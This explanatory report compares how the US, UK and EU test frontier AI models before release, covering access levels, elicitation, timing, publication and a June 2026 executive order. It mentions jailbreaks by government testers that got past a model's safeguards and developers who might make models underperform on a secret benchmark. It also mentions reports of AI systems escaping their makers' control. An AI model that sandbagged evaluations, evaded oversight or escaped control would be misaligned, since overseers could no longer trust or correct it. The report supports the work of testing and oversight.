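# Government testing of AI models before release: the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and its member states

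## What is a government test before release, and how can two regimes differ?

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. People in the field use "test" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Developers routinely test their own models. Since late 2023, governments have also begun testing models, concentrating on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They mainly test how well a model can attack computer systems, but they also look at biological and chemical weapons and at models that act without supervision.

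In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In the United States, the work is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute and part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both bodies get access to models before release because developers agree to provide it. The European Union instead has a law, the AI Act, and an AI Office within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under that law. It also has a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the EU has little capacity to run such tests itself.

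### From the offer of access to the report

The fullest public record comes from two joint exercises that the US and UK institutes ran in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff write, review and approve their experiments before a model arrives, including a draft report and the headline statements they expect to make. They prepare in advance because access periods are short, and a team that began designing tests on the first day would spend most of its time on design. They also give each main company and each exercise its own code name, and share details only with people on a named list, who learn what they need for their part.

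The developer then gives the testers access. Usually the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay on the developer's servers, and the testers send prompts and read the answers through an API, an interface between programs. A public model comes with safeguards against harmful use, including refusal training, filters and account checks. If the model refuses to write an attack program, the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. The AI Security Institute therefore wants both the version meant for release and a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Testers use the helpful-only version to measure what the model can do and the release version to measure how well the safeguards work.

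Developers do not always supply all of that. The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested did not have all the protections planned for the public version, but it was not a purpose-built helpful-only model. By May 2026, it had become common for American tests to use models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

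How long the testers need depends on what they find. The AI Security Institute described three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. They cover many areas, but with low confidence that they have found the limit of the model's ability.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual work on the model, new attack strategies and some probing by experts.
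- Elevated tests take several weeks and can include trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

A surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

Testing involves a surprising amount of repair work. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff ran a development set of tasks, checked the results for such faults, and adjusted prompts and environments. They then ran the full set, found remaining bugs, went back to the development tasks, and ran everything again before writing up. This is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts. Without it, a tester can mistake a formatting problem for a lack of skill. Even after this work, US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover further techniques. They had also spent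 much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so their scores are closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an upper bound.

In both exercises, the institutes reported their findings to the developer before release, and the public saw a summary only afterwards. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, appeared on 19 November. For o1, the summary appeared 13 days after release.

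### Own tests, private audits and licences

People confuse a government test with three other things. This matters for policy because each of the three gives a government something different.

A developer testing its own model has the advantages of time and inside knowledge, but it also chooses what to test and what to report. A government can require companies to hand over their results, as the United States did for a while, without testing any models itself. Under this kind of reporting duty, officials learn what the company found but have to trust its method.

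A private audit looks much more like a government test. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names the two institutes alongside METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models and made its own assessment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, uses the term "external evaluator" for a body that tests a model and is independent of its developer. Private and state testers use many of the same techniques, but a state tester can also draw on secret knowledge of real attackers and their methods, and can call in colleagues who have it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber part of that test.

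Neither institute grants licences, meaning permission to release a model. In their review *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses a model's safety. US AISI and UK AISI likewise warned readers not to take their results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. The institutes are cautious partly because the science is young and partly for political reasons. The order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026 explicitly rules out licensing and preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

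### Six points of comparison

Two governments can both claim to "test models before release" and mean very different things. Six points account for most of the difference. In the table, the developer Tarn, its model Tarn-5 and the countries of Norland and Sudland are invented.

| Point | What to ask | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Can the government insist on access? | Norland has a memorandum that Tarn can end by letter. Sudland has a statute, with fines for refusal. |
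| Timing | How early does access begin, and how long does it last? | Norland gets Tarn-5 thirty days before launch. Sudland gets it on launch day. |
| Depth of access | Which version, which internals, what information? | Norland tests a version without refusal training. Sudland tests the customer version, which refuses most tasks and so scores low. |
| Risks tested | Which dangers does the test cover? | Norland tests hacking only. Sudland adds pathogens and the manipulation of voters. |
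| Consequence of a bad result | What follows if the model proves dangerous? | Norland telephones Tarn, which adds a filter. Sudland forbids sale until a second test. |
| Publication | Who reads the findings? | Norland prints a two-page summary a month after launch. Sudland informs its ministers and nobody else. |

Sudland has the stronger law but learns less about the model. A statute doesn't guarantee a good test, and a regime with no legal powers can still get early access to a model without its safeguards.

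Regimes can differ in their *legal basis*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the American memoranda of 2024 as "non-legally binding agreements". They covered two companies, and others could stay out. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on developers, which it calls "providers". Providers of the most capable models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have extra duties. Many duties attach to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU.

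*Timing* covers when access starts and how long it lasts. Under the EU Code, an external evaluator should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With one to three weeks, they argue, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window can delay release. It also makes it more likely that the version tested in the first week differs from the one customers get, because developers keep changing a model until launch. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it is still unclear how similar the proxy must be to the released model.

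*Depth of access* needs more explanation, since the jargon hides a good deal. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model into three levels:

- With black-box access the tester can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access the tester can also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word fragment, and can fine-tune it on custom data.
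- With white-box access the tester can view and alter the model's internal states (its activations) and training signals (its gradients), and can change the objective used in fine-tuning.

Testers also differ in how much information they have. A tester may know little more than the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards, or may hold the developer's full internal evaluation reports. The paper combines model access and information into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The researchers interpret these levels as matching three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code itself does not define what "appropriate" access means in practice.

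On this classification, black-box access can include a helpful-only model with the filters switched off, which is most of what a tester needs to find out whether a model can break into a network. It cannot give confidence that nothing has stayed hidden. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers working on a model's internals found abilities that questioning had missed entirely. Developers also have reasons for their reluctance. A skilled tester can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities alone, and an evaluator who learns how to get past a company's filters holds information that an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements, though they concede that these measures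 take staff time.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so from release day anyone with the hardware can run and test it. Depth of access is then no longer an issue, and the only advantage of early access is that testing can start sooner.

The *risks tested* vary even between two exercises by the same institutes. The Claude and o1 tests both covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but only the Claude test covered the strength of the safeguards. For cyber risks, testers may use puzzles or a cyber range, which is a simulated network where they can try attacks without touching real systems. A narrow test can be a sensible choice, but it provides no evidence that the risks it leaves out are low.

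The Claude test also shows that little may follow from a bad result. Both institutes attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US team got past the safeguards in most cases, and the British team could do so routinely. They told Anthropic before release, and Anthropic released the model, a decision that was the company's alone. The institutes noted that other systems had the same weakness and that a company may have other protections, so this was hardly a scandal. Governments also have powers other than testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

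*Publication* of a full account of a test helps other scientists check it, but it also helps developers train to the test and attackers learn from it. The trade body techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. In both joint exercises, the British side withheld its biology findings while the US side published its own. Leaving out detail can mislead readers. NIST's summary of the o1 test gives the model's success rate on British "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks as 36%, while the joint technical report gives it as 46%. The report counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, but the summary doesn't specify its measure. A reader with only the summary would conclude that o1 did worse than the best comparison model, which also scored 46%.

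### How government testing began

Both governments acted in the same week. Britain's Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to the science secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute grew out of the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce and opened on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its job as testing new types of frontier AI before and after release. Companies at the summit agreed that governments should do this. Early in 2024, the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment tests on models from leading companies.

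President Biden imposed a limited requirement on AI developers. His executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) drew on the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their own red-team tests, in which staff or contractors play the attacker.

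The administration began applying the duty in late January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in Boak (2024), *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release. The duty could not give it that knowledge, because companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests and no official ran any of them. The Commerce Department later proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finalized it when the order was revoked, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*.

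The US government tested models with their developers' consent. The US AI Safety Institute started work in February 2024, and in April it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. On 29 August it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive the companies' major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. The two joint exercises followed that autumn and winter. By November the British institute had evaluated 16 models, some of them already public.

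President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, immediately ending the duty to submit test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The memoranda survived because they depended on the companies' agreement rather than the order. CAISI later renegotiated them, and they became the basis of the American regime.

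## How does the United States test models before release?

The United States tests models through two arrangements that developed separately. The older one is a set of agreements between individual developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. An executive order of June 2026 created the newer one. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers take part in both voluntarily. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Americans have argued since then about how voluntary the system is.

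### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI renegotiated the Biden-era agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the instructions of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's announcement outlines roughly how an evaluation works. A developer takes its new model to CAISI, which Lutnick has made the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI's staff test the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they regularly send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government that CAISI convenes. The developer may then improve its product but doesn't have to. The agreements also cover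 joint research, tests after release and testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use the government's secret information about attackers.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST does not separate tests done before release from those done after, and one "evaluation" could be a few days of automated questions or several weeks of expert work.

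CAISI does all this on only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The AP calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but gives no headcount. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. This was presumably Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described in May as newly appointed. The head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI.

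CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits an order of 29 September, described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, that directs the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. All five agreements predate the name change.

Outsiders now learn much less about the work than they did in 2024. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that CAISI had been told to stop issuing public reports, amid worry that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That worry would justify withholding the details of an attack, but it is a weaker reason to withhold everything, since the 2024 summaries reported success rates without giving instructions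 for breaking into a network. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

### Executive Order 14409

The second arrangement began with Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for security holes. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May officials were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used.

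The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June applies to models regardless of who their customers are, but developers' participation is voluntary. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final version gives it at most 30. In *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the law firm A&O Shearman interprets the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

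The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave three officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark to measure how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to work out with developers a voluntary framework for early access. The officials were the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA).

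Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, wants to use this process for its unreleased Tarn-5:

1. Tarn asks the government whether Tarn-5 is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
2. If Tarn-5 is covered, Tarn can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure protect Tarn during this period.
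3. Tarn and the government choose the trusted partners together.
4. Tarn releases Tarn-5 to the public. The order has no provision on when or whether this may happen.

The 30 days are a maximum, so Tarn could offer the government two days and still comply with the order. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the 20-day minimum that the EU Code sets for most external evaluations. The period ends with the release to trusted partners, and the public release can come later. The NSA can hardly judge whether a model passes the threshold without testing it, so it presumably needs some access before the 30 days begin, but the order sets no terms for that access.

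The trusted-partner stage is meant to let defenders use models that find software flaws quickly before attackers can. This fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about defence. The order creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

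The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as a measure of a model's offensive capabilities. So under the order, the government learns nothing about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. For that information, it still depends on CAISI's agreements, which cover national security risks more broadly.

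The order does not mention CAISI, and it includes the Commerce Department only as one of several offices to consult, through the director of NIST. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that CAISI plays a role in the testing framework, so the two arrangements overlap in practice. The government has not said publicly which body runs which tests.

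### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The next day officials briefed companies on it at staff-level meetings. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft. The White House announced no agreements afterwards. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, it had not confirmed which companies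 would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model.

Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish the framework's text and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what outsiders could not tell about it.

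The order explains only part of this secrecy. It requires the benchmark to be classified, and there is a decent argument for that, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them to avoid designation. This argument does not apply to procedural rules, such as how long the government keeps a model or who may look at it. The order neither requires nor forbids publishing those rules.

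Outsiders can guess some of the contents, because the order lists what the access rules should deal with. The things they cannot work out are more important:

- how well a model has to score before the NSA director designates it as covered
- which companies have signed up
- who can be a trusted partner, and whether a foreign government can (the administration had for a time blocked testers outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*)
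- how the framework treats open-weight models

Open-weight models are awkward for the whole design. A developer can give a hospital network access to a closed model a month before everyone else and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once it has published a model's weights. Officials discussed open-source models with the companies in August. But Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published. Only the big companies have read the rules, so a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will fall under them.

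### The National Cyber Director and the pull towards the White House

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House, was involved before there was an order. In late April 2026 it held two meetings, one with technology and cyber companies and one with trade groups, about the security problems that Mythos and similar models raised. It also discussed the early plan for Pentagon-led tests.

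The office's role is modest on paper. Under the order, the departments consult the director when they design the benchmark and framework, and again when the NSA decides whether to designate a model. The office runs no tests and cannot designate a model itself. In practice, Sean Cairncross, the director at the time, had more influence. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story, credits him with implementing the order. He clashed at times with colleagues and industry officials over how to strengthen oversight without burdening companies.

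Cairncross was also involved in the older arrangement. Around April, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage CAISI jointly with the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources are anonymous, but the two accounts are consistent.

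In November, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the decision said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. It is unclear whether Davies also takes over his part in running CAISI.

Critics who spoke to the AP fear that proximity to the White House could lead officials to soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring a neglected centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss now that CAISI has stopped publishing, because outsiders could not tell whether officials had changed a finding.

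### What follows from a bad result?

The order requires very little in response to a test result, and any response depends on the developer's cooperation. If the NSA finds that a model is highly capable at hacking, the developer may give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners. The order contains no power to delay or forbid a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. After a bad result, the developer can still strengthen its filters, and defenders can start patching vulnerabilities.

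On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and to Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version that Anthropic had just released. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* stresses that the public lost access to the models altogether as a result.

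This was the strongest action any part of the government had taken against a released model, and the testing regime played no visible part in it. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak reported by Amazon apparently triggered the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon wanted to designate a "supply chain risk", so it is hard to know how much of the decision was about safety.

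The legal basis was also weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the "deemed export" theory, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, is a strained fit for access to a model. The government could instead have put models on the list of controlled items, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the Biden-era rule that was supposed to create the category for model weights.

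A milder case followed two weeks later. OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had asked for this limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request delayed the public launch by about two weeks.

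Critics on both sides of American politics concluded that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited launch. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really involuntary preapproval, and he now thought events had proved him right. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that the steps together create a licensing regime, though no single step does. It believes OpenAI complied because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

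That last claim is an inference about motives. A company would also grant such a request, and lose two weeks by doing so, under a working voluntary system. The timing counts against this innocent reading, as does the lack of any published rule on what happens if a company refuses. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can take such a step in secret, without a court or Congress being able to check it.

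A formal licensing system would probably need a statute. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory clearance without a new law or existing authority, and that the order invokes no such authority. It argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose clearance without one. Informal pressure is much harder to challenge, because a company that has agreed to a request has little basis for a lawsuit.

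### The accord of 29 September

In September, after a series of reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", and on 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The list does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, but does include Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

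Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

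Unlike a government test, this kind of audit assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could accurately report that every control worked without measuring how well the model can hack. The accord names no common auditor or method, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves. None of the four layers involves CAISI or the NSA, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The state laws that provide for audits of AI developers also rely on private auditors, so they do not expand what the government itself can test.

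Outside auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit an evaluation firm's access or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the AP what purpose government testing still serves if companies build their own evaluation systems and also hire outsiders. One answer is that CAISI can bring in people with security clearances and doesn't need the developer's fees, although, like the private firms, it needs the developer's permission.

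### Should testing stay voluntary?

The administration's first argument is that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. The order attributes American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation", and presents cooperation with companies as the way to improve security. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the aim as an "early look" at powerful models, which makes the government more aware of the risks without requiring developers to obtain a licence. A second argument is that voluntary testing is practical. CAISI got five major developers to agree to testing without any new law, and they frequently supply models with the safeguards removed. The agreements are also easier to adapt than a statute as the technology changes.

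The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours a system in which developers give CAISI access to any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, because this would need no new legislation. It argues that a mandatory checkpoint would eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it is a weaker argument for the present system after the events of June, when an administration used its power over a model's release without any such checkpoint, and so without the procedures and appeals that a statute might have included.

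Developers have been fairly receptive to government testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In the accord, the companies take responsibility for the safety of their own technology, but they also accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Zuckerberg called the commitment by every major American lab to several layers of audit and review a significant positive step that should give people more confidence. A voluntary system also serves developers' interests, because they can protect their trade secrets by contract and keep control of the launch date.

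The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, accepts the order's goals but objects to how it distributes authority. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it, leaving no outside expert able to catch a mistake. She also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a given bank or utility qualifies.

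Her first point goes slightly further than the text of the order. Three departments build the benchmark jointly, and the director of the NSA has to consult several others before making a determination. But all of them are in the executive branch and work from classified tests, so there is no outside check.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation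 with the NSA and CISA. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies but less so of the government, because Liu wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to designate them. A laboratory that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's threshold is wrong. Even so, a second team reviewing the same classified evidence would be better than none. Publishing the criteria for partners would take even less effort and reveal no secrets about the tests.

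None of this would require a developer to hand over a model. A framework of 7 October from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would have NIST write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test those systems continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

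Congress has passed no such law so far, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Cantwell could then chair the Commerce Committee again, as she did until 2025. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

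## How does the United Kingdom test models, and where does it depart from the US?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs developers' consent to test their models, as CAISI does. But AISI has far more money, examines a wider range of risks and still publishes results. Its weakness is that most leading developers are American, so its access depends on the US government as well as the companies.

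### The institute and its resources

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said a state body was needed partly because national security tests require secret knowledge. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and share its research with allies (statement republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

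Answering a question in the House of Lords in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd said the AI Security Institute's work covers cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute also studies how AI could influence people's views, how well safeguards hold up, and how people could keep control of a system that doesn't behave as they intended. For some of this work, it collaborates closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

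AISI belonged to that department until the summer of 2026. On 24 July the government announced that responsibility for it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to spread AI through public services and promote growth, so AISI now answers to the same part of government as the people promoting AI. Critics of CAISI's growing closeness to the White House worry about political pressure on its findings. The same concern applies to AISI, although its publications give outsiders more to check than CAISI's do.

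The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year, which fits the Associated Press' estimate that CAISI has about an eighth as much. Press reports also mention £240 million committed in 2025. The institute doesn't give that total, referring only to "long-term resourcing commitments", but the two figures are compatible, since £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at the current rate. Business Standard calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

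AISI spends much of its money on people who could earn more elsewhere. It has over 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and says it designed itself "like a startup in the government" to combine official authority with the flexibility of a private firm. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until Henry de Zoete took over in 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff who have worked at AI companies know how those companies build and protect their models, but they may also have friends there or hope to go back, which is a reason to have outsiders read the results.

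The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has priority access to computing capacity in shared national research programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but its own share is unclear. Closed models usually stay on their developers' servers, so AISI probably needs this capacity mainly for open-weight models and its own research. AISI also funds other researchers. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants under its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and had raised £27 million with its partners.

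### How AISI gets models and what it gives back

AISI has voluntary agreements with major developers, including one it reached with Microsoft in 2026. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

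These arrangements took time to work. Companies promised access at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but the House of Commons science committee later said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get unreleased models. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, Computer Weekly reported. The joint American and British exercises in late 2024 showed that access was possible, at least to two companies' models.

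A developer that gives AISI access to a model gets AISI's findings before release. These include the results of an attack on the developer's defences by specialists who have seen competitors' models and can consult the intelligence services. AISI says its collaborations also give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their systems and allow it to support the companies' safety decisions.

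### AISI and CAISI on the six points

| Point | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements, with no statute behind them. | Voluntary agreements with CAISI, and a voluntary framework under the order of June 2026. |
| Timing | Before and after release. AISI's planned tests last from a few days to several weeks. | CAISI tests before and after release. The order allows up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. |
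| Depth of access | AISI wants both a helpful-only version and the release version, but does not always get them. | CAISI often gets models with reduced or no safeguards, and can test in classified settings. |
| Risks tested | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, crime, autonomous systems, influence on people, and the safeguards themselves. | CAISI covers national security risks. The order's benchmark covers cyber only. |
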